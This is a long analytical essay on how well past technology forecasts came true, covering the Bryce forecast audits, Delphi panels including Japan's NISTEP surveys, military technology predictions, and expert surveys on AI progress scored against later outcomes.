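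Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, on Muehlhauser's reading. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, whereas answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. How much they knew is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list. An informed reader might have thought business use of computers was obvious.

### How Bryce scored old forecasts

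The most detailed audits are three studies by one American company, first called the Tauri Group and later Bryce Space and Technology. In 2011 it analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. Carie Mullins extended the work in a report dated 13 August 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that report found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most other attributes, and that quantitative trend methods did better on timing than opinion did. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers the third study, which Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy. That study includes forecasts about population, the economy and the environment as well as technology, all made at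 least ten years ahead.

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for the 2018 study, and the researchers dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. From the remaining 16, published between 1964 and 2000, they extracted 769 forecasts. They counted a forecast as assessable only if it had a clear time frame, an identifiable method and specific wording, and if enough time had passed to check it. They excluded eight that were too vague or were only claims that one thing would cause another, leaving 761.

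The researchers used a fixed dictionary to interpret loose language. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. They treated "will", "should" and "likely" as predictions that the event would happen, and left out forecasts that said only that something "may" or "could" happen. They counted a stated probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, and 40% or less as a prediction that it would not. These rules made the forecasts easier to check but removed differences in confidence, so the study can't show whether events that forecasters called near-certain happened more often than those they called likely.

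They then recorded separately whether the event had happened and, if it had, the signed timing error. They also gave each forecast a combined verdict. Under what they called the 30% rule, a forecast was a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a span of ten years, so it succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

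A forecast could be literally true and still fail under these rules, because the researchers treated "by 2000" as a prediction for the year 2000. For a 1964 forecast that a technology would exist by 2000, the window ran from about 1989 to 2011. If the technology arrived in 1985, the forecast would count as a failure because the arrival was too early.

The auditors treated "within ten years" as a range and measured the timing error from its midpoint. Simon's chess prediction would therefore have an error of +34.5 years, compared with +29.5 years if measured from its deadline. This method makes sense if the forecaster considers every year in the range equally likely, but it is harsh on someone who is only naming a latest date.

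To verify a forecast, researchers usually looked for two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked the result. They verified 435 of the 761 forecasts, 15% of them using a single authoritative source, and ran out of time or information for the rest. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded.

Even among the verified forecasts, 41% needed a moderate or large amount of interpretation. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would use a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but armies had used the bazooka since 1942. The researchers assumed that the forecasters meant something else.

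### How many failures were about timing

The 2018 study found that 152 of the 435 verified forecasts (35%) were successes. For the statistical analysis, Mullins removed 12 outliers, all failures with timing errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 forecasts. The events in 236 of these had happened, including all 152 successes. The remaining failures were therefore 84 forecasts whose events happened at the wrong time and 187 whose events had not happened.

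| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened inside the window | 152 | 36% |
| Event happened outside the window | 84 | 20% |
| Event had not happened when last checked | 187 | 44% |

Of the 271 failed forecasts in this collection, 69% failed because the event had still not happened and 31% because it happened at the wrong time. Putting the outliers back raises the share of timing failures only to 34%.

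But the forecasts counted as "had not happened" failed in different ways, and some of them cannot come true late. One forecast put Latin America's annual economic growth between 1980 and 2000 at 5.4% to 7.3%. The actual average was 2.3%, and later growth cannot change that. The researchers also did not look for a date if a forecast had wrongly said that something would stay the same.

In the mid-1970s NASA predicted that by 2000 it would be possible to build fully closed life support for large crews, recycling everything they needed. A search in 2018 found that this was still not possible, so the researchers treated the forecast as censored, recording only that the technology had not arrived by then. NASA also predicted spacecraft antennas 180 metres across for a certain radio band, but in 2015 they were no more than nine metres across. The researchers noted that the band is attractive because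 it allows smaller antennas, so calling the giant antenna delayed would be misleading.

NASA's forecast of a reusable heavy rocket that lands vertically and makes launches cheap could be counted as either realised or unrealised. Such a rocket existed by 2018, but the researchers recorded the forecast as unrealised because there was not yet evidence that the rocket could make launches cheap. If they had ignored cost, they would have recorded the forecast as realised about thirty years late, measured from the middle of its date range.

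The outliers also include some false timing errors. In five of the twelve, the researchers dated the event to before the forecast was made. The largest error, 42 years, comes from a 1964 forecast for 1984 whose event they dated to 1942. The rocket weapon forecast has the same dates. A forecaster is unlikely to predict something that has already happened, so these errors more likely come from the wording of the forecasts or from how the researchers read it.

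### Whether events came early or late

The 2018 study, like Fye and colleagues, concluded that forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late. In the 2018 data, events came an average of 1.0 year earlier than predicted, weighted by the number of events. The average size of the error, ignoring direction, was 6.1 years.

These averages cover only the 236 events that had happened, so they share the bias of any average over realised forecasts. Most of the documents made predictions for 2000 or earlier, and the researchers were still checking for missing events in 2018. An event predicted for 2000 could therefore be included in the average only if it was at most 18 years late.

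Including the 187 open forecasts could reverse the result. If only a quarter of them concern events that could still happen, and each was 18 years overdue, counting them at that delay would change the average from 1.0 years early to 2.2 years late. The true figure depends on how many of the 187 could still come true, which the published totals do not show. A safer conclusion is that the events that happened came early about as often as late, and that many others were overdue.

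The averages also include errors that are zero by definition. When a forecast gave a growth rate for a whole period and was right, the researchers took the last year of the period as both the predicted and the actual date. A wrong growth forecast usually had no date. This makes the forecasts' timing look more accurate than it would if the study included only events such as inventions, which can happen in any year.

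### Experts and trends

Because expert methods produced "the highest number of forecasts whose events had been realized", Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If this were generally true, a planner could ask experts which technologies to prepare for and use trends to estimate the dates.

The 2018 study does not support this division of labour. The table splits each method's success rate into the share of predicted events that happened and the share of those that happened within the window. It leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

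| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Inside the window, if it happened | Average signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 73% | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 60% | −0.4 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 65% | −1.4 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 63% | −0.8 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 53% | −6.3 years |

Expert forecasts came last on both occurrence and timing, and by a wider margin on occurrence. With outliers removed, 49% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, meaning that the event happened within the forecast window, compared with 17% of those based on expert opinion, a ratio of 2.8 (with outliers included, the rates were 48% and 16%). Trend forecasts were twice as likely as expert forecasts to be realised, and the realised ones were 1.4 times as likely to fall inside the window. Most of the gap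 therefore comes from events that experts predicted but that had not happened.

The experts' average error of −6.3 years covers only the one-third of their predicted events that had happened, so it does not show that they were too cautious.

The trend methods and the experts were predicting different things, so this result does not mean that trend methods are better at predicting occurrence. About half of the quantitative forecasts came from a 1969 United Nations study of urban and rural population. Many population forecasts give a date when a growing number will reach a certain level. If the number keeps growing, it will reach that level eventually, even if the date is wrong. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study in which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation questioned a panel of specialists about the distant future. An invention that the panel expected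 might never appear, because it was impossible or because nobody wanted it.

The panel also forecast unusually far ahead. More than 24% of the expert forecasts had time spans of over 35 years, the longest in the collection, and all of those failed. Anyone who compares methods without accounting for time span will attribute failures to the method that are due to the difficulty of the questions.

Mullins gives Gordon and Helmer's document a success rate of 16.4%, the lowest of any document with more than 15 verified forecasts, but the same table lists 11 successes out of 61, or 18.0%. Ten successes would give the lower figure. Ten is the total for expert opinion as a method, and one of the document's forecasts came from a scenario instead. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

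Two NASA documents from the mid-1970s allow a fairer comparison of quantitative and qualitative forecasting, since both predicted space technology up to 2000. *Outlook for Space* used quantitative trends, and 19 of its 28 verified forecasts succeeded (68%). *A Forecast of Space Technology* used qualitative trends, and 15 of 37 succeeded (41%). This suggests that using quantitative trends helps even when the subject is similar, although two documents are a small sample and their forecasts could differ in difficulty.

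The NASA documents also show that a forecast can be both "expert" and "quantitative". According to the notes in Bryce's database, each forecast in *Outlook for Space* came from one person who was active in research on that technology. Specialists also made the trend forecasts in the other document. The label "expert opinion" refers to the procedure of asking people for their judgement, so forecasts made by other methods can also come from experts.

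The 2013 finding could have a similar explanation if its expert forecasts were about events that were more likely to happen. It also depends on whether "highest number" means a count or a share, because a method that produces more forecasts will tend to produce more that come true. Wise's older audit gives little reason to expect experts to be better at predicting either whether or when events will happen. It found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specific expertise was not related at all.

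Testing whether experts are better than trend modellers at predicting either occurrence or timing would require giving both groups the same list of events and waiting for the outcomes. Neither of Bryce's published comparisons did this, so the 2013 finding should not guide a choice between methods.

### What a random guess would score

To give the 36% success rate a baseline, Mullins compared it with that of an imaginary guesser who picks a date at random, up to 36 years ahead. In this comparison, the event is equally likely to occur in any year of a 59-year period. Under the 30% rule, the guesser succeeds 21% of the time, so the forecasters as a group did clearly better.

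The comparison is a weak test of occurrence because the imaginary event always happens, so the guesser can only get the date wrong. A real forecaster can also predict something that never happens. Among forecasts of events that happened, 64% fell inside the window, as did 53% of those made by experts. These figures are probably too high, since they leave out events that are still to come and include the growth forecasts with automatic errors of zero. Still, they suggest that the experts did poorly overall mainly because they predicted things that did not happen.

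Mullins also concludes that all seven methods beat the guesser, but the test showed only that none scored below the guesser's 21% by a statistically significant margin. Expert opinion scored 17% and a small group of forecasts based on reviewing other sources scored 13%, both lower than the guesser.

The 30% rule also affects the comparison between short and long forecasts. It allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nearly eleven for a 36-year forecast, so a random date is much more likely to succeed for the longer one. Mullins calculates a random guesser's chance of success for each length, which can be compared with the actual results.

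| Length of forecast | Success rate | Guesser's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 34% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 23% to 38% |

The forecasters' success rate hardly changes with the length of the forecast, and Mullins concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the success rate from guessing rises steeply with length. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest were at best little better than guessing. Forecasters' advantage therefore seems to shrink as they look further ahead.

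Mullins tested how much the results depended on the 30% window by trying windows from zero to 100%. The comparison with guessing gave fairly similar results until the window changed by about 20 percentage points. Qualitative trend forecasts were unusual in that a slightly wider window made little difference to them, because their timing errors were mostly either under a year or extremely large.

### How the choice of documents changes the result

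In the 2013 study, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven or more years ahead did. The 2018 study used the same rule and many of the same methods, and all its technology forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, yet 37% succeeded. These forecasts should have been at least as hard as the 2013 study's long-range ones, because many looked more than twenty years ahead and the 2013 study had removed such forecasts as outliers.

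The most likely explanation is that the documents were different. Open Philanthropy selected its documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the results may not apply to ordinary forecasts. In the 2018 study, success rates ranged from 18% to 68% among documents with at least fifteen verified forecasts, so a different selection could easily have changed the overall rate by ten percentage points or more.

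Forecasts in the same document are not independent. Two entries in NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology* predict that an Earth-observing satellite will send back 10^13 bits of data a day by 2000. No satellite did, so one mistake counts as two failures. In another case, the researchers cited Landsat 4, launched in 1982, as evidence for two forecasts because it had exceeded the data rates predicted for both 1990 and 1995. The 423 forecasts therefore provide less evidence than 423 independent forecasts would, and significance tests that treat them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

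### Military technology and the advantage of computing

Kott and Perconti (2018) report much better results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

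A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built a complete system that passed its tests, had put it on sale or was using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require armies to have adopted it widely, because adoption also depends on politics and wars. They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, Kott and Perconti scored this as a statement that it would be, whereas Bryce would have excluded the forecast.

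Kott and Perconti point out that 0.76 is far higher than the 14% in the 2013 study, but the two figures measure different things. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived in 2001 counted in full. Under the 30% rule, a prediction made in 1996 for 2020 would fail if the technology arrived in 2001, because that is more than seven years early. The 0.76 score therefore measures occurrence by a fixed date and does not reflect timing errors before it. The paper also came out in 2018, so some technologies it marked as missing still had two years to appear.

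They also count successes in two other ways. The share of predictions that pass is 81% if a rating of 0.5 is enough, and 89% if a prediction only has to describe an area where research has advanced and is still active. The last measure counts some predictions as successes even though nobody has yet built the systems they describe. It may help a research manager decide where to invest, but as a score for occurrence it treats censored forecasts as correct for as long as people keep working on the technology.

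Predictions about information technology scored much higher than those about physical systems. The 38 predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were correct, but no more than about half were correct in any other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

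Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and that forecasters could see this. A steady trend helps forecasters judge whether a technology will become affordable and roughly when. Such trends may also explain part of the success of quantitative methods. Trend methods need a trend to extend, so forecasters may use them most often on the subjects that are easiest to predict.

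The audits provide much less evidence about whether-errors of the opposite kind, in which an event happens that nobody expected. None of the forecasts in the 2018 study's data predicted that something would *not* happen before a certain date. Kott and Perconti's list includes a few such forecasts, such as one that no ground or air vehicle would carry laser weapons, but they did not look for important technologies that all five sources had missed. They call such misses just as serious as false predictions, because an unforeseen weapon can catch an army unprepared.

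## Expert panels asked both whether and when

Most large studies that ask experts about future technology use the *Delphi method*, which originated at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The method replaces open discussion because people in a meeting may follow a persuasive speaker or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Organisers usually report the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

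Gordon and Helmer used this method in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) for the forecasts that later had an 18% success rate in Bryce's audit. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each of six panels answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per round.

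The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that seemed "urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years". Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, the experts divided their probability for each item among future periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

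### How "never" became a date

Gordon and Helmer placed "never" at the far end of the time scale, after the year 3000, and did not report a separate probability that an event would ever happen. The 50% year therefore combines doubt about whether the event would happen with doubt about when.

In the model F(t) = p × G(t), the 50% year is when p × G(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose an expert thinks that the event, if it ever happens, is equally likely to come in any of the next 50 years. If the expert is sure it will happen (p = 1), the 50% year is 25 years away. It is 33 years away if p is 0.75 and 42 years away if p is 0.6, although the expert's view of the timing is the same in all three cases. If p is below 0.5, even at 0.49, the answer is "never".

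The panel's median can hide the experts who answered "never". If 40% of the panel choose that answer, the median is still a date. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%. This helps to separate doubt about whether an event will happen from doubt about when, because an expert who gives it a 75% chance of ever happening has no such year. But their charts show only the 50% years.

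Japan's national Delphi surveys report the "never" answers separately. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), reports that 40% of the experts in the 1996 survey said completely paperless offices would never be widespread, yet the forecast date was 2009. Only 11% said "never" to a similar question about paperless processing for most office work. NISTEP thought the difference probably came from how strictly people read "100%". A "never" answer can therefore depend on the question's wording as much as on the expert's view of the technology.

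### What repeated rounds change

Repeated rounds bring experts' answers closer together, but the median date can move a long way. Gordon and Helmer's panel first gave 2050 as the median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality. The median moved to 2000 in the next round and to 1983 in the last. For chemical control of hereditary defects, the median moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. Gordon and Helmer had reworded some questions between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed, so they could not tell how much of these changes was due to the feedback.

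The Japanese surveys ask the same questions in two rounds. In 1996 the average date was 0.72 years later in the second round than in the first, and the spread of answers shrank by about a quarter. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found a similar pattern in a later survey, where the dates for about 20% of topics moved two or three years later. In 1996, respondents who claimed a high degree of expertise on a topic were more optimistic, giving dates 1.5 years earlier than respondents as a whole.

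A narrower spread in the second answers means only that the experts agree more, so it doesn't show that those answers were better. A test would have to keep the answers from every round and score each set against the outcomes, with separate scores for occurrence and timing. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanies a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, notes that validation studies are rare and often leave out the conditions under which the panel worked. This makes it hard to know which parts of the procedure improve accuracy, or when a result from one panel will apply to another.

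### How many of Japan's forecasts came true

Japan has run its survey about every five years since 1971, with several hundred to more than a thousand topics each time. Each topic describes a development that might happen within about thirty years, such as the practical use of a device. In 1996 NISTEP asked expert subcommittees to judge the topics from the first two surveys.

| Survey | Topics assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
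|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 588 | 151 (26%) | 225 (38%) | 212 (36%) |
| 1976 | 549 | 114 (21%) | 232 (42%) | 203 (37%) |

Later follow-ups gave slightly higher totals. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. The most recent check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that an earlier check had found unrealised. Again, about 70% of the 1,596 topics had come true at least partly.

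These totals depend heavily on the "partly realised" category. NISTEP put a topic there if one of its several parts had happened or if some of its requirements had been met. It also put topics there when their wording was too vague to judge, so a vague forecast had a good chance of counting as a partial success.

Different checks of the same survey also give different results. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives figures for each survey after about twenty years. For the second survey, it reports an unrealised share of 16% in 1994, but NISTEP's figure for 1996 is 37%. For the first survey, the fully realised share falls from 28% in 1989 to 26% in 1996. Events that have happened cannot later become unrealised, so these differences must come from the judges or the choice of topics.

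NISTEP's choice of topics inflates the share that came true in some fields. Its subcommittees assessed every topic with a forecast date of 1996 or earlier, but they included later topics only if these had already come true at least partly. In the 1976 survey, 17 of the 18 assessed space topics (94%) had come true at least partly. The survey also contained 14 space topics that were forecast for after 1996 and had not yet happened, so the share for all 32 was 53%.

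The mix of questions also affects the share of topics that are fully realised. After about twenty years, that share was 28% for the first survey but only 10% for the fifth. Over the same five surveys, the share of short-term topics fell from 24% to under 2%, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the experts' foresight declined. The Institute for Future Engineering also points to the growing number of topics about widespread use, which judges tend to rate as partly realised because adoption depends on social conditions.

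### Late, or not coming

The Japanese follow-ups record whether a topic had come true by the day of the check, but not when it did. Yokoo explains that nobody compared expected and actual years because it is often hard to pinpoint when a topic came true. The unrealised topics are censored, meaning we know only that they had not come true by the day of the check.

The 1996 check covered two surveys made five years apart, so we can use it to find out how many topics are merely late. A topic that the 1971 panel expected in 15 years had five more years to come true than one that the 1976 panel expected in the same time. The table groups topics by how far ahead the panel placed them and gives the share that had at least partly come true by 1996.

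| Years from survey to forecast date | 1971 survey | 1976 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 86% | 87% |
| 10 to 14 | 76% | 71% |
| 15 to 19 | 59% | 54% |
| 20 to 24 | 35% | 30% |
| 25 to 29 | 26% | 21% |
| 30 or more | 22% | 8% |

In each of the four middle rows, five extra years go with five extra percentage points. (The bottom row includes only 13 topics from the 1976 survey.) If most of the missing events had been just a few years late, the extra time would have made a much larger difference, so most of them were either very late or not going to happen. This comparison assumes that the two lists were about equally hard. NISTEP notes that the second survey followed the oil crisis and included many alternative fuels that became too expensive once oil prices settled. If that made the second list harder, the extra five years account for less than the full five-point difference.

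Yokoo reached a similar conclusion from the longer record. The share of fully realised topics rises with time, but the unrealised share, about 30%, does not fall. This resembles the plateau in a cure model, and Yokoo takes it to mean that these topics either cannot be realised within a few decades or have become obsolete.

Some of the unrealised topics are clearly obsolete. The fifth survey forecast that an international network based on ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would cover almost every country by 2004. Other technologies made it unnecessary, so it will not be built later either. But people still want to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. The second survey dated this to 1993, the third to 1999 or 2003, the fourth to 2002 or 2005, and the fifth to 2007 or 2011. There are two dates where two panels considered the topic. The ninth survey, in 2009, forecast a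 drug by 2023.

### Whether the panels expected events too soon

Nobody can calculate an average signed timing error for the Japanese surveys without knowing when the events happened, but several pieces of evidence suggest its direction. Of the topics that the 1971 panel expected by 1995, about 204 had not come true even partly by 1996, while only about 20 of those it expected later had already come true. For the 1976 survey, the figures are about 175 and 49. Overdue topics outnumber visibly early ones, but this comparison cannot show early events that were also due by 1995, such as one due in 1990 that happened in 1985.

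The comparison between overdue and early topics is less lopsided in percentages than in counts, because the panels gave few topics a late date. In the 1971 survey, about 36% of the topics due by 1995 were overdue, while 24% of those due later had come true early. Yokoo found that 20–30% of the topics due after each twenty-year check had already come true at least partly.

Many of the topics that came true early were in biology and medicine. In the fifth survey, 46 life science topics were forecast for after 2010, and 29 of them had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo lists 13 topics from this survey that came true more than five years earlier than forecast, but the judges rated all 13 as only partly realised. One of them was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's process of thought, which shows that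 a partial rating could be generous.

The cloning of animals from body cells is a clearer case. In 1971 the panel expected this for laboratory animals in 2000. The sixth survey asked about livestock just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and its experts predicted 2015. Measured from the announcement, the signed timing error was −3 years for the 1971 panel and −18 years for the sixth survey. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide the opinion of a minority who expect a breakthrough.

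Experts' revisions suggest the opposite. The sixth survey repeated 382 topics from the fifth, held about five years earlier, and the average forecast date for those topics moved 6.3 years later, from 2006.8 to 2013.1. Forecasts moved at least three years later for 342 topics and at least three years earlier for only two.

This is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because organisers have little reason to ask again about an event that has already happened. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, its expected date moves five years later after five years without it, even if the original forecast was correct. This selection could explain much of the 6.3 years. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the original dates were about 15 years away on average and most of the events would not have happened yet anyway.

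In *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), contributors to a 1969 Delphi study reviewed their own forecasts. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

### Whether the panels knew which events would happen

A success rate of 70% on occurrence may reflect the choice of questions more than the experts' skill, because anyone who answers "yes" to everything will do well on a list of mostly likely events. Gordon and Helmer's panel chose inventions that it already considered feasible. In Japan, the experts seriously doubted few topics. At least 30% of respondents answered "never" for only 72 of the 644 topics in 1971 and 20 of the 656 in 1976.

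NISTEP's figures allow a rough test if we treat a forecast date of 1995 or earlier as a prediction that the event would happen by the 1996 check, and a later date as a prediction that it would not. The table compares the panel's share of correct answers with the shares from always answering "yes" and always answering "no", neither of which takes any knowledge of technology. It covers all the topics in each survey, and the panel's scores are estimates from rounded percentages.

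| Survey and standard | Panel's dates | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, partly realised counts | 65% | 58% | 42% |
| 1976, partly realised counts | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| 1971, only fully realised counts | 35% | 23% | 77% |
| 1976, only fully realised counts | 43% | 17% | 83% |

On the generous standard, the panels beat always saying "yes" by 7 and 13 percentage points. Their dates therefore contained some information about which events would happen by 1996, but most of their success came from which events were on the list. On the strict standard, always saying "no" would have been right about twice as often as the panels were. How well the panels judged occurrence therefore depends on how much a partial success counts.

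The "never" answers were also informative, but they may add little to what the forecast dates already show. Of the 72 topics from 1971 that at least 30% of respondents thought would never happen, 81% were unrealised in 1996, as were 90% of the 20 such topics from 1976. But 78% of the 1971 topics with forecast dates after 2000 were unrealised too, and experts tend to give late dates to events that many of their colleagues rule out. Testing whether the "never" answers add information would require comparing topics that have the same forecast date but different shares of "never" answers.

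To rule out the effect of easy questions, someone other than the panel would have to choose the events and include many that informed people doubt. The experts would estimate the probability that each event happens by a fixed deadline and, assuming it does, the date. A second group without special knowledge would answer the same questions, knowing only how often events on similar lists had come true. If the experts still scored better on occurrence, the choice of questions could not explain it.

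## AI surveys and forecasting tournaments, scored

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. She asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a high-school essay. For each task, they gave the 10%, 50% and 90% dates that Levermore later put through the stretch test. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year.

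### Nine expected, ten happened

Levermore checked the list in February 2023 and judged that ten tasks had become feasible within 5.5 years of the survey. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Levermore's count had a 90% range of 7 to 15, and the experts' answers were compatible with 6 to 17.

The Brier score was 0.21 in this version of the analysis and 0.19 in another, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. In both versions, it worsened to between 0.26 and 0.29 when Levermore made all the waiting times 1.5 times longer or shorter. Applying the same rounding to the published list of tasks gives 0.21 for the original dates, 0.24 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The original dates still score best, but by less than Levermore reported.

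This is fair evidence that the dates, taken together, were not much too early or too late, but weaker evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first.

| Experts' estimate for 5.5 years after the survey | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 4 | 4 |
| Less than 50% | 6 | 18 |

The experts gave eight of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of happening by then, and four of the eight did. They gave the other 24 less than a 50% chance, and six of those happened. If we count 50% or more as a "yes", the experts were right on 22 of the 32 tasks, as someone who said "no" to every task would have been.

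The Brier score leads to a similar conclusion. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks would succeed could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's single random shuffle of the forecasts raised the score to 0.31, but the average over all shuffles is only 0.27. The rounding counts against the experts, because it treats 24 of the tasks as 10% chances even where their answers implied more. The experts probably knew something about the order, though less than the match between nine and ten suggests.

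In Levermore's assessment, AI progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding but more slowly in games and robotics, so the errors cancel out.

### The same list in late 2026

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander counted 11 tasks as achieved by 2023 and dated each one, which allows timing errors to be measured. Six tasks, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, came four or five years before the experts' median date. Two came in the predicted year, and three were up to a year late. The average signed timing error is −2.1 years.

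That average leaves out six tasks that had reached or passed their median date without being achieved: translation, telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Alexander counted six tasks as early and six as late, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. But the delays were still growing for the tasks not yet achieved.

Both gradings stop in 2023. Since then, AI has achieved the two tasks that the experts placed furthest in the future. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. The other was to prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture met that standard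 in May 2026. Levermore's label for the task also requires the AI to come up with the theorem, as Simon's prediction did, but the matrix multiplication result met that condition the same year.

| Task | 10% date | 50% date | Happened | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2026 | 2066 | 2026 | −40 years |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2031 | 2051 | 2025 | −26 years |
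| Write simple Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | 2021 | −5 years |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Sort lists much longer than those in training | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | +1 year |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2018 | 2021–22 | Not by 2023 | At least +1 year |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least +3 years |

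The signed timing error compares an event only with the middle of a forecast, so it can be very large when the forecaster was unsure. The error for theorem proving was −40 years, but the experts had given it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. If their probabilities were accurate, about three of the 32 tasks should have arrived by their 10% date. At least two did, and so did a third, making video of a scene from a new angle, if Alexander's date for it is right. The error on the Putnam task is harder to excuse, because the result came six years before even the 10% date.

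By mid-2026 the median date had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. In Alexander's 2023 grading, 17 of those had not yet been done, including assembling any Lego set and beating the best human runners over five kilometres. Some may have been done since, but the six that were already due in 2023 would still count as late. The definition of "feasible" makes the rest hard to score, because a laboratory may be able to do a task it has never tried in public.

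### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and wording. About 740 researchers answered, most of them new. In Alexander's grading, nine of the tasks had happened by 2023, and all nine came before the new median date. Eight came so early that they fell outside the experts' 90% range. (Alexander counts transcription and the video task as achieved when grading the first survey but not when grading the second. Including them would bring the total to 11 early arrivals.)

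AI had already done some of these tasks before the survey. An AI system beat leading poker players in 2019, but the experts surveyed in 2022 gave 2027 as the median date. Respondents may have assumed that Grace would not ask about something already done. That wouldn't explain their errors on the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

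Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that reflects how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. An answer of "six years" means 2022 in the 2016 survey and 2028 in the 2022 survey. If so, the median date for a task should have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas it would not have moved if respondents had a fixed date in mind. The median task moved three years later, halfway between the two predictions. The mean shift was only about one year, because the experts moved three hard tasks 14 to 29 years earlier, including theorem proving (from 2066 to 2037) and the Putnam competition (from 2051 to 2027).

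On this account, the good timing of the 2016 survey was partly luck. Forecast waits of five to ten years from 2016 ended around when language models improved rapidly, while similar waits from 2022 ended long after that.

### How the wording moved the dates

The survey's most important question was when AI could do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace asked for the date of "high-level machine intelligence" with this ability, the median answer was 2061. When she asked, after questions about particular jobs, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median was 2138. Grace regarded the two questions as equivalent. If such AI arrived in 2040, the signed timing error would be −21 years for the first wording and −98 years for the second.

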